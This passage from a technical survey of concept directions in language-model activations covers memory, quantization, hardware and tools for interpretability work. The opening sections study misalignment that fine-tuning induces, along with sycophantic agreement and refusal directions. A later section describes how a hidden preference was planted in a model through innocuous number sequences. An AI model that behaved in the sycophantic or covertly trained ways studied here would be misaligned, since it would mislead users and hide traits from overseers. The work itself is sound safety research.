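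Nadaf's interventions are stronger evidence for a shared structure. Nadaf had the original model, before any fine-tuning, process identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains. These subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones, although subspaces for writing style overlapped even more. When Nadaf projected the shared subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time.

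The projection also kept the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed its ability to represent any reckless speaker. Projecting the subspace out only after fine-tuning removed about a third of the misalignment. The rest may depend on directions specific to each fine-tuning run, like the ones Drake and Eberstadt found.

Behaviour can also change a great deal while an older direction keeps working. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 41%. Applying an honesty vector from the original model to the fine-tuned one lowered that rate to between 21 and 24%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but the result doesn't establish this. If the direction had rotated by 45 degrees,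 71% of the old vector's length would still lie along the new direction. But because the old vector kept working despite the large change in behaviour, a change in sycophancy need not come from a change in geometry either.

### The comparisons side by side

The conclusions about moral foundations and about five of Drake and Eberstadt's six pairs are based only on cosines. The conclusion that factual truth and sycophantic lying are separate is based on probe transfer, which adds little information beyond a Mahalanobis cosine. Interventions provide some support for the other conclusions.

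| Concept pair | Measure | Baseline | Functional test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of truth, Ying and colleagues | Probe transfer, up to 0.99 | 0.5 for guessing | Steering in the 8B model, without random directions | Largely shared, with some specific parts |
| Factual truth and sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues | Probe transfer, about 0.55 | 0.5 for guessing | No adequate test | Different directions in the chat model; separate use not shown |
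| Sycophantic and genuine agreement, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* | Cosine, 0.99 falling to 0.07 | Early layers, as a rough check | Steering, with both behaviours measured | Shared early, partly separable later |
| Agreement and praise, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* | Cosine below 0.2 | None for noise | Steering, with both behaviours measured | Separate |
| Giving in on facts and on opinions, Baez and colleagues | Cosine, 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama | None for noise | Steering with each other's vectors | Shared in Gemma, partly separate in Llama |
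| Harmfulness and refusal, Zhao and colleagues | Cosine, about 0.1 | None suitable | Opposite effects on a question about harm | Separate roles |
| Six moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson | Average cosine, 0.26 | 0.013 for unrelated concepts | Interventions without random directions | Related but distinct; cosines alone |
| Misalignment from four fine-tunings, Drake and Eberstadt | Whitened cosine, 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.75 to 0.84 between training runs | Removal, for code and medicine only | Mostly distinct; cosines alone for five pairs |
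| Misalignment from three fine-tunings, Nadaf | Agreement between shifts, 0.90 | 0.11 for random adapters | Removing and adding a shared subspace | A shared part that affects behaviour |

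## How much memory the analysis needs and what reduces it

One concept direction for each of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers takes up 2.6 MB in total. But a researcher has to load 140 GB of weights to compute these directions, and saving every activation from 1,000 texts of 500 tokens would take another 655 GB. A program can avoid much of the activation storage by updating means and covariances while the model runs. Storing the weights in fewer bits also saves memory, but it is riskier because it changes the model whose geometry we want to measure.

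### Weights

The weights take

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers usually release models with 2 bytes, or 16 bits, per weight. Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits reduces the total in proportion:

| Number of weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
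| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 500 GB |

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights. This saves computation but not memory, because different tokens use different weights. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, but all 671 billion have to be available. At 4 bits per weight, the formula gives 336 GB. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks ran the 4-bit version on three H200 processors in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), to study reasoning that a model does not write out. They report 110 to 130 GB on each processor, or 330 to 390 GB in total. Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, took four H200s at 4 bits.

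Splitting a model across processors reduces the memory each one needs, but not the total. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) divided the 812 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B among 96 processors with 40 GB of memory each. Each share was only about 8.5 GB, but memory use peaked at 37.1 GB per processor, partly because their method of splitting has each processor temporarily assemble whole layers to run them. Splitting changes the geometry only by tiny rounding differences.

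Someone with one small processor can instead run the layers one at a time. The program loads the first layer, passes every text through it, keeps the results in ordinary memory, and loads the second layer in its place. A layer of the 70B model takes about 1.7 GB, and the activations passed from one layer to the next take 8.2 GB for 1,000 texts of 500 tokens. This method works well for extracting directions, since the program loads each layer only once. It is very slow for steering experiments, because the program has to reload every layer for each token the model generates.

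### Quantization and concept directions

Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its weights. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the program divides the weights into groups, often of 64, and chooses a scale for each group. If the weights in a group run from −0.7 to 0.8, it might use steps of 0.1 and store 0.23 as 0.2. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, so the 70B model takes about 37 GB. The activations usually stay at 16 bits, but they are computed from the rounded weights, so concept directions may move.

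Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared refusal directions from full-precision and simulated lower-precision versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the difference in means between 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts. The 8-bit direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the full-precision one. At 4 bits the cosine was 0.9647, an angle of about 15 degrees.

To check whether noise could explain that angle, Varshney measured the split-half cosine inside each quantized model. It was 0.983 at 8 bits and 0.980 at 4 bits. The 4-bit direction's cosine with the full-precision direction was 0.9647, which is below its split-half value by about three times the typical variation between random splits, so rounding had rotated the direction. Any rotation at 8 bits was too small to detect. The test is conservative because the full-precision and quantized models processed the same prompts and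 shared much of their sampling error, while two halves of a contrast set do not.

Varshney's version of the earlier noise formula predicts the split-half cosine from the number of prompts:

h ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ is the distance between the group averages, measured in standard deviations of a typical dimension. With n = 89, ρ = 61 and d = 1,536, κ is about 218 and h is 0.982, close to the measured values. An earlier study reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of full-precision and compressed Llama-2-7B, but not the number of prompts used to get it. Varshney estimates that with 512 prompts in each group, directions computed from two halves of the prompts would have a cosine of 0.992 to 0.997 without compression.

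Larger models give similar results. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) extracted steering vectors for sentiment and for length of reasoning from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using the same contrast pairs at each precision. The cosines with the full-precision vectors were 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits (angles of about 4 to 9 degrees) and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits (about 8 to 19 degrees). In *One Vector or Many?* (2026), 8-bit rounding shifted the average change that the paper's steering method makes to activations by 2 to 3%, no more than refitting the method at full precision did.

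These studies compare each direction with its own full-precision version, but a comparison of two concepts depends on whether the angle between their directions changes. If each direction rotates by 15 degrees, and the rotations are unrelated to each other and to the concepts, the cosine between the directions is multiplied by 0.9647², or 0.93, so 0.50 becomes 0.47. If both directions instead rotate towards the same third direction, two perpendicular concepts end up with a cosine of 0.07, more than four times the random baseline for 4,096 dimensions. A small cosine from a 4-bit model could therefore result from the rounding.

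Quantisation can change a model's behaviour much more than it changes its directions. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference by fine-tuning it on number sequences. A copy of the model instructed to love pandas had generated the sequences, which never mentioned pandas. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned model gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for a control. Quantising the model to 4 bits with HQQ raised the probability to about 64%, while using NF4, another 4-bit method, lowered it to about 29%, although the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by less than 4%. Under HQQ, the direction that fine-tuning had added to the activations kept up to 98% of its strength.

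Masud and Shefa also shuffled HQQ's rounding errors within each group of 64 weights. The preference was between 0.2 and 1.6 times as strong as in the 16-bit model, depending on the shuffle, so the arrangement of the errors mattered as well as their size. The preference was stable at 8 bits. It was also stable at 4 bits in models trained on text that openly expressed it, which suggests that openly trained behaviours are less fragile. The study covers only one preference in one model, with two training runs of each kind.

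Quantization can also weaken the whole model. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, 4-bit rounding reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy on school maths problems from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. To tell whether steering damages a 4-bit model's reasoning, a researcher therefore has to compare the steered model with the unsteered 4-bit model.

A probe from the full-precision model may need a new threshold as well. Varshney showed with synthetic readings that adding the same amount to every reading can reduce accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. The AUROC doesn't change, because the readings stay in the same order. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift of this kind, but only 17 to 37% of the loss when the signal itself had become weaker.

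On this evidence, 8-bit weights are usually adequate for measuring angles. At 4 bits, both directions and the split-half cosines should come from the quantized model. If the claim is about the original model, extracting the directions at full precision one layer at a time is slower but safer. Experiments on behaviour should use the precision at which people will run the model.

### Saved activations

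Saving activations takes

memory = prompts × tokens × layers × d × bytes per number

For 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens on Llama 3 70B, at 2 bytes per number, this is

1,000 × 500 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 655 GB

A program can move the activations out of GPU memory after each batch, so their total size mainly determines how much disk space the project needs.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, multiply the same formula by the number of activation types saved. They save the attention output, the output of the rest of the layer, and the residual stream. For an 80-layer model with a d of 8,192, a 1,500-token text takes 1.97 GB per type, or 5.9 GB for all three. Saving all three is partly redundant, because subtracting either output from the change in the residual stream gives the other, apart from rounding.

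*SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025), which steered models to keep private information out of their reasoning, estimated that one layer of a 32-billion-weight model needs about 64 MB per example. This assumes 2,000 tokens, a d of about 8,000 and 4 bytes per number. For 3,714 examples, the total is about 240 GB per layer. The study's steering vectors used only the last token of each input, which reduces the total to about 0.12 GB by the same formula.

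Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied how activations change as a model reasons, which left them less room to reduce storage. They had each model attempt most of 1,500 programming, maths and logic problems five times. They saved activations from only five layers and every tenth token, but their public archive still takes up about 3 TB. Saving every token at those layers would have taken about 30 TB.

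Brauer and colleagues saved activations from DeepSeek V3 for 10 to 100 tokens per example, at 61 layers, with d = 7,168 and 2 bytes per number. The formula gives 9 to 87 MB per example, which is consistent with the 50 MB they report. The activations came to about 50 GB per experimental condition and about 1 TB for the two models together, more than the 840 GB that both models' 4-bit weights take up on disk.

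The simplest way to reduce memory use is to store each number in 2 bytes instead of 4. Most models already compute their activations at 16 bits, so for those models the extra 2 bytes add no information.

Saving one token per text reduces the 655 GB in the example to 1.3 GB. Averaging each text's tokens, or pooling, saves as much memory. Both lose information about position. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the markers after it, a difference that an average over all tokens would blur. Averaging also makes cosines depend on text length, but it can give better probes. Ying and colleagues compared training on the last token, on the average and on every token separately, and chose the average because those probes transferred well between kinds of truth.

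Skipping layers saves less memory than the other remedies but combines well with them. Ying and colleagues kept every layer for models with 3 to 8 billion weights, every second layer at 14 billion, and every fifth layer at 70 billion. Keeping every fifth layer at 70 billion leaves 16 layers, which reduces 655 GB to 131 GB, or 1.3 GB to 0.26 GB with one token per text. However, two directions may separate between the saved layers. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement fell from 0.99 to 0.07 between layers 10 and 25. Sampling every fifth layer would show the fall but could misplace its start or end by several layers. One can first look at widely spaced layers, then run the model again and save every layer in the range where the cosine changes.

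### Running sums

Means and covariances require no saved activations. For each group of texts, a program needs to keep only the number of activations so far, n, and two sums:

s = Σx and Q = Σxxᵀ

It adds each activation x to the sums and then discards it. At the end, the mean and covariance are

m = s/n and Σ = Q/n − mmᵀ

If a single dimension has the values 3, 5 and 7, their sum is 15 and the sum of their squares is 9 + 25 + 49 = 83. These two sums give a mean of 15/3 = 5 and a variance of 83/3 − 25 ≈ 2.67, the same as we would get by keeping all three values.

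We need only s and n to compute a difference-in-means direction. At 4 bytes per number, the sums for two groups at all 80 layers of the 70B model take 5.2 MB. Their size doesn't depend on the number of texts or tokens, so averaging over all 500,000 tokens in the example takes no more memory than using only the last token of each text.

The sums need more precision than the activations. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many models use, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a running total of ones would stop growing there. Using at least 4 bytes for each sum avoids this. Subtracting mmᵀ also loses accuracy when the mean is large compared with the spread, which is often the case when activations share a large component. Subtracting a rough estimate of the mean, taken from the first few hundred texts, from every activation before adding it to the sums solves this problem. The covariance and the difference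 in means stay the same as long as both groups use the same estimate.

Split-half cosines require separate sums for different parts of the data. If we divide each group's texts into 20 blocks and keep a sum for each block, the sums take 105 MB in total for all layers. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 blocks into two equal halves, so one run of the model gives more than enough split-half comparisons. We can also use the sums for a permutation test that shuffles whole blocks.

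Other statistics can be added up in the same way. Brauer and colleagues measured how much attention each section of the prompt received. A full record has an entry for every pair of tokens in every attention head, so they summed the entries for each section as they went and kept only the totals.

*LEACE* needs no stored activations either, since its formula contains only means and covariances. If the label of every activation is known, the paper's "oracle" version does not even need a d-by-d matrix. Let z be 1 for activations with the concept and 0 for the others, and let p be the share of activations with it. For a concept that is either present or absent, the oracle formula reduces to

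r(x) = x − δ(z − p)

where δ is the difference in means. Activations with the concept move by −(1 − p)δ and the others by +pδ, which gives both groups the same average. This takes one vector of 33 KB at each layer of the 70B model. It suits experiments on a labelled contrast set, but not a deployed model, where nobody knows the labels in advance.

Running sums don't keep each text's activations, so one can't use them to find outliers, clusters or months arranged in a circle. They also can't be used for ordinary logistic regression or a Recursive Feature Machine, which go over the individual activations repeatedly. When one token per text is enough, storing the 1.3 GB of activations is better than keeping only sums. Running sums are most useful when the analysis uses every token.

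### Covariance matrices

A covariance matrix has d² entries. At 4 bytes each, one layer of the 70B model takes

8,192 × 8,192 × 4 = 268 MB

and all 80 layers take 21 GB. For Llama 3 8B the figures are 67 MB and 2.1 GB. The average Jacobian behind the Jacobian lens has as many entries, so each layer's lens takes the same space. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so one can store just over half of it without losing anything. One can also process the layers a few at a time, if running the model more than once is acceptable.

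If there are fewer texts than dimensions, storing the activations takes less space than storing their covariance matrix. With one token from each of 1,000 texts, the activations take 33 MB per layer at 4 bytes per value, an eighth of the matrix's size, and one can compute the covariance from them at any time.

Some calculations do not need the matrix. The Mahalanobis cosine of two probes is the correlation between their readings, so for existing probes we can record the readings on each text and discard the activations. For 24 probes and 1,000 texts, the readings take 96 KB, and we can compute the cosines between all 276 pairs of probes from them. Whenever we train a new probe, we have to run the model again unless the activations are on disk.

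Another option is to keep only the axes along which the activations vary most. Ying and colleagues estimated that the activations they studied had an effective dimensionality below 100, out of 8,192, so most of the variance lay along relatively few axes. Storing 100 axes takes 3.3 MB per layer, compared with 268 MB for all 8,192.

Whether this is safe depends on whether the calculation uses the covariance or its inverse. The Mahalanobis cosine of two probes uses Σ, in which the high-variance axes count most, so dropping the others often does little harm. The Fisher direction uses S⁻¹, in which the low-variance axes count most, and a matrix rebuilt from 100 axes has no inverse. The remedy is to treat the variance along all the remaining axes as one constant, c. If u₁ to u₁₀₀ are the axes we kept, with variances λ₁ to λ₁₀₀, then

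S⁻¹v ≈ v/c − Σ (1/c − 1/λᵢ)(uᵢ·v)uᵢ

This requires storing only the 100 axes, their variances and c. However, treating the other 8,092 axes alike can rotate the Fisher direction, as adding a constant to the diagonal can. Both concepts need the same approximation, and it is worth checking one layer against the full matrix.

Keeping only the diagonal reduces the memory for a layer to 33 KB but discards every correlation between dimensions. In Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte's tests on general benchmarks, the Mahalanobis cosine then no longer predicted how well probes transfer.

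The finished directions take even less memory. A direction at one layer of the 70B model takes 33 KB, and 1,000 concepts at all 80 layers take 2.6 GB. The table of cosines between 1,000 concepts at one layer takes 4 MB. The Euclidean cosines can be recomputed from the directions alone, but most other ways of measuring angles also require the covariance.

### Gradients

Everything so far needs only a forward pass, which runs texts through the model from the first layer to the last. Some methods instead optimise a direction by its effect on the output. They start from a rough direction, compute how a small change to each of its d numbers would change the result, adjust the numbers and repeat. Wollschläger and colleagues found their refusal directions this way, and distributed alignment search finds subspaces similarly.

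Training all the weights of a 70B model in the usual way takes about 840 GB of memory before the model processes any text. In the scheme that Pettyjohn and colleagues use, each number being trained takes 12 bytes: 2 for its value, 2 for its gradient and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser uses to choose the size of each step. When we optimise only a direction, the model's weights are frozen and need no gradients or running averages. The weights still take 140 GB at 16 bits, but the direction adds only 98 KB.

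The larger extra cost comes from intermediate values inside the layers. A gradient is a chain of derivatives, and the derivative of a nonlinear step depends on its input. The derivative of x² is 6 when x is 3 and 10 when x is 5, so the program has to know what x was. It therefore keeps these inputs from the forward pass until it has worked back through the layers. For a standard transformer, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, give the memory per layer as

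sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes

where s is the number of tokens in each text, b the number of texts processed together, h the length of an activation (d in the other formulas) and a the number of attention heads. With one text of 500 tokens, h = 8,192 and 64 heads, each layer takes 219 MB and 80 layers take 17.5 GB. At 2,000 tokens the total is 147 GB. Four times as many tokens take more than eight times the memory, because attention compares every token with every other.

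These figures are too high for a frozen model. In the formula, 14 of the 34 units are inputs to linear steps, and the program needs these inputs only to update weights. Leaving them out, along with the values for dropout (a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network), reduces the 17.5 GB to about 8.5 GB. Modern attention programs save more memory by not storing the comparisons between tokens. The gradient also has to go back only to the first layer where we add or remove the direction. If we steer at layer 40 of 80, the first 40 layers need no stored values, but removing a direction at every layer requires stored values for all 80.

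The standard way to reduce this memory is recomputation, also called activation checkpointing. The program saves only the activation that enters each layer, and reruns the layer from it when it needs the values inside. This takes 2sbh bytes per layer, plus the full amount for the one layer being worked on. Memory falls from 17.5 GB to about 0.9 GB for the 500-token text, and from 147 GB to about 4.5 GB for the 2,000-token text. The gradients are the same apart from possible rounding differences, so no geometric information is lost.

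Recomputation takes extra time because it adds a second forward pass. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models for robots and other physical systems, puts the extra computation at roughly 33%, and Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30 to 40% more running time. The 33% figure applies when we train the weights. A backward pass then takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the second forward pass adds about one third to the total. With frozen weights, the backward pass takes only about as much computation as the forward pass, so recomputation adds about 50%.

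Recomputing only some values takes less time than recomputing all of them. According to *Know What You Need* (2026), programs most commonly keep some layers' linear outputs as well and recompute the rest. *Cosmos 3* ranks operations by how much computation each stored byte avoids, then stores the results of the highest-ranked ones until the memory runs out. Korthikanti and colleagues recompute mainly the part of attention whose size grows with the square of the text's length. Combined with a better way of splitting the work across processors, this reduced memory for intermediate values fivefold and removed over 90% of the extra running time caused by recomputation.

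Processing fewer texts at a time also reduces memory use. Wollschläger and colleagues, whose largest model had 14 billion weights, used batches of 16 prompts but processed one prompt at a time, adding up the gradients before changing the direction. Memory therefore had to hold the intermediate values for only one prompt. For directions that had to be independent of one another, the results varied a lot between runs, so they trained five candidates for each and kept the best, which multiplied the running time without increasing the memory needed.

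### Scores over the vocabulary

The output layer can take a lot of memory because it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a batch of 32 texts of 500 tokens and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, the scores take 8.2 GB at 4 bytes each. Extracting directions from activations doesn't need these scores, so the program can stop before the output layer.

Methods that compare output probabilities do need the scores. Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation, for example, penalises a direction if removing it changes the model's responses to harmless prompts. Pettyjohn and colleagues also needed the scores to train lenses, which translate activations inside the model into predictions of the next token. They estimate about 7 bytes for each pair of text token and vocabulary token, to cover scores, probabilities and gradients. Processing a batch of 262,144 tokens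 all at once would take 235 GB on Llama 3.3 70B. Processing it 2,048 tokens at a time takes 1.8 GB, and they measured peak total memory use of 35.5 GB on the processor that held the lenses.

If even a small batch is too large, the program can work through the vocabulary in pieces. To turn scores into probabilities, it needs the sum of their exponentials, so it can add each piece to a running total and then discard that piece's scores. Comparing only the most likely tokens takes even less memory but changes what the method optimises. In GPT-2, training lenses on only the 256 most likely tokens reduced peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB. Accuracy fell slightly for the lens at the last layer and much more for those at early layers.

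Smaller batches do not reduce the memory needed for the lenses themselves. Pettyjohn and colleagues placed 482 lenses in the 70B model. Full d-by-d matrices for all of them would have taken 388 GB, including gradients and running averages, so they built each lens from two thin matrices with 64 columns or rows, which reduced the total to 6.1 GB. In GPT-2, lenses trained in this form had an error within 7% of that of full lenses at the last layer, while cutting a full lens down to the same size after training raised its error by 54%. The same may be true of other large matrices fitted to activations, so it is better to choose the smaller form before fitting than to compress the result.

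### Savings and losses side by side

The savings below are for Llama 3 70B, with 1,000 texts of 500 tokens. The figure for recomputation is for one text.

| Remedy | Saving | Geometric information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the model across processors | A smaller share each; same total | None |
| Running one layer at a time | Weights in GPU memory, 140 GB to 1.7 GB | None, but too slow for most steering |
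| 8-bit weights | 140 GB to 70 GB | Little; rotations up to about 9 degrees in tests |
| 4-bit weights | 140 GB to about 37 GB | Rotations of about 8 to 19 degrees; behaviour can change more |
| Activations at 2 bytes instead of 4 | Half | None if the model computes at 16 bits |
| Last token only | 655 GB to 1.3 GB | Whatever only the other tokens' activations hold |
| Average over tokens | 655 GB to 1.3 GB | Differences between positions; cosines depend on text length |
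| Every fifth layer | 655 GB to 131 GB | Changes between the saved layers |
| Running sums for means | 655 GB to 5.2 MB | Individual texts, and so outliers, clusters and curves |
| Covariance from 100 axes | 268 MB to 3.3 MB per layer | Differences among low-variance axes, which affect Fisher directions |
| Diagonal of the covariance | 268 MB to 33 KB per layer | All correlations between dimensions |
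| Recomputation | 17.5 GB to 0.9 GB | None; about 50% more computation with frozen weights |
| Smaller batches | In proportion to the batch | None |

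## Who can run the analysis, and on which models

Anyone with a good gaming computer can extract and compare concept directions in a model with 8 billion weights. The same analysis of the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, requires a server with eight of the newest data-centre GPUs. Outsiders cannot analyse the leading closed models, such as Claude and GPT-6, in this way because their developers do not release the weights.

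### Hardware for each size of model

The weights have to fit in GPU memory with some room to spare. The table gives a typical large model for each kind of hardware, with the memory its weights take:

| Hardware | GPU memory | With 16-bit weights | With 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer GPU | 24 GB | 8 billion (16 GB) | 32 billion (about 17 GB) |
| One H100 | 80 GB | 32 billion (64 GB) | 70 billion (about 37 GB) |
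| Eight H200s, one server | 1,128 GB | 405 billion (810 GB) | 1 trillion (about 555 GB) |
| Eight B300s, one server | about 2,300 GB | 1 trillion (2,000 GB) | 2.8 trillion (about 1,560 GB) |
| Sixteen H200s, two servers | 2,256 GB | 1 trillion (2,000 GB) | 2.8 trillion (about 1,560 GB) |

Eight H200s can hold a 405-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight, but not a trillion-weight model, which would need 2,000 GB. At 8 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model takes 1,000 GB and barely fits.

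The spare memory holds the values the GPU is computing and the key-value cache, where attention stores what it needs from earlier tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights used about 70 GB and one with 4 billion used about 17 GB, in both cases 9 or 10 GB more than the weights take up at 16 bits each. The larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion weights per token, but it needed about four times as much memory as the smaller one. It scored 93.75% on 256 school maths problems and the smaller model scored 92.58%, so a model that needs more memory is not always much more capable.

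Long texts need a larger cache. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, a page for a compressed version of a trillion-weight model, reports that the original takes about 555 GB, which leaves no usable space for the cache on four H200s with 564 GB in total. The compressed version takes 422 GB because its developers merged some of the experts. This is a poor solution for studying geometry, because merging experts produces a different model, whose concept directions may have changed.

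### The leading open-weight model

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion weights. IT之家's *Day-0 支持* reports that the model ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on people's use of AI agents. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 5.6 TB and almost fill the GPU memory of five servers with eight H200s each.

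In practice it needs much less memory, because Moonshot designed the model for 4-bit weights. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, and according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained K3 with its weights rounded to 4 bits from the first stage of post-training, so the training could compensate for the rounding. Rounding an ordinary model to 4 bits can rotate its directions away from those of the original, but this is less of a concern here because the 4-bit model is the one Moonshot released and people use.

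K3 takes about 1.56 TB, since its 4-bit format also stores scales and some weights use more than 4 bits. K3.1 Pro should need a similar amount. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), K3 is easiest to run on eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355X processors. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running it on two older servers, with 102.75 GB of weights on each GPU. On 12 November, the rental company Spheron (2026) charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300s at its spot rate, the lower price for machines it can usually reclaim at short notice.

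An hour or two may be enough to extract a set of directions. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports capturing activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model, at 14,000 tokens per second on one eight-GPU server. At that speed, 1,000 texts of 500 tokens take 36 seconds. K3 uses about three times as many weights per token, but at a third of the speed the texts would still take less than two minutes. Downloading K3's 1.56 TB at 1 GB per second takes 26 minutes, so most of the rented time would go on getting the model ready.

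Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more data than computing a difference in means. To train one, Goodfire captured one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, 6,000 times as many as in the example. The capture took ten servers about six hours, and the compressed activations filled about 33 TB of disk.

K3 has 40 times as many weights as Llama 3 70B, but its activations take up hardly more memory. It has 93 layers and a d of 7,168, so saving every activation for the 1,000 texts would take 667 GB, compared with 655 GB for the Llama model. A covariance matrix for one layer would be slightly smaller. The growth of open models has therefore made them harder to run without making their activations harder to analyse.

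K3's design complicates the analysis in another way. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, besides the usual running total, K3's layers can read the residual streams of earlier layers directly, and attention determines how much they take from each. If we erase a direction only at layer 40, a later layer may still read it from layer 39. An erasure experiment would therefore have to erase the direction at every layer from the one where the concept first appears. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro keeps these connections.

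### Which models researchers have studied

Most interpretability research has used much weaker models than the best available. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers and rated the largest open-weight model in each by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%. Better open-weight models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the cost and difficulty of running them held researchers back.

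Those figures are now out of date, partly because small models have improved. The first LLaMA model with 7 billion weights scored about 35% on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B scores about 69% and needs almost the same hardware. A laboratory could therefore have left the survey's weakest group without buying new GPUs.

Some researchers have also moved to much larger models. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained lenses on Llama 3.1 405B, and Brauer and colleagues worked with models of 671 billion and 1 trillion weights. But many comparisons of concept directions published in 2026 still used models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The largest open models have grown from 405 billion weights to 2.8 trillion, so the size gap between them and these small models has widened, even though small models have become more capable.

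### Sending the experiment to the model

Researchers without a large server can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service developed at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It keeps large models loaded on shared hardware, and researchers send it their experiments through a Python library called NNsight. An experiment runs in four steps:

1. The researcher writes code that specifies which activations to read or change, and what to compute from them.
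2. NNsight records these operations as a graph without carrying them out, and sends the graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the model on the researcher's texts and carries out the operations at the specified points in the forward pass.
4. NDIF sends back only the results that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model reads "The truth is the". This inverts the meaning of the output, so the model writes, for instance, "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers can run the same code on their own computers or on NDIF, so they can develop an experiment on a small model and then repeat it on a large one.

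Computing the averages on the server greatly reduces data transfer. In Llama 3.1 405B, where d is 16,384, one layer's activations for 1,000 texts of 500 tokens take up 16 GB, while the difference-in-means direction takes up 66 KB. Petals, an older service that spreads a model over many volunteers' computers, has to send activations to the user and back whenever the user wants to change them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals with NDIF over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. Sending 16 GB over that network would take about four and a half minutes each way. They found that the two services were about equally fast at running a model normally, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations.

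NDIF also saves the time it takes to load a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with a machine reserved for one researcher, using models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion weights or more, because larger models took longer to load on the reserved machine, while the delay from communicating with NDIF stayed roughly constant. Several researchers can use one loaded copy at the same time, because changing the activations in one experiment does not alter the model for anyone else.

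NDIF has one server with eight H200s and six with four A40s each. An A40 has 48 GB of memory, so each of the smaller servers can hold a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits. The H200 server can hold Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model on NDIF's home page, but not K3, even at 4 bits. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1 models. Access is free, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone in the world can use NNsight on their own hardware.

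### Capturing activations at full speed

A researcher who has the hardware can still lose a lot of time to slow software. Companies that serve models to the public use programs such as vLLM, which keeps GPUs busy by processing tokens from many requests together. This makes activations difficult to capture, because one batch can contain pieces of dozens of unrelated texts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, solved this problem with an add-on called vLLM-Lens. It uses vLLM's records to work out which tokens in a batch belong to which request, then copies or changes activations only for the relevant request's tokens. It moves the copies to ordinary memory, compresses them without loss and returns them with the model's answer. A batch can therefore include one request with a steering vector, another with a probe and a third with neither.

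When several GPUs share a layer, they combine their results at the end, so each has a complete copy of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens captures activations from only one of the GPUs to avoid saving duplicates. It adds steering vectors on all of them so that their copies stay identical.

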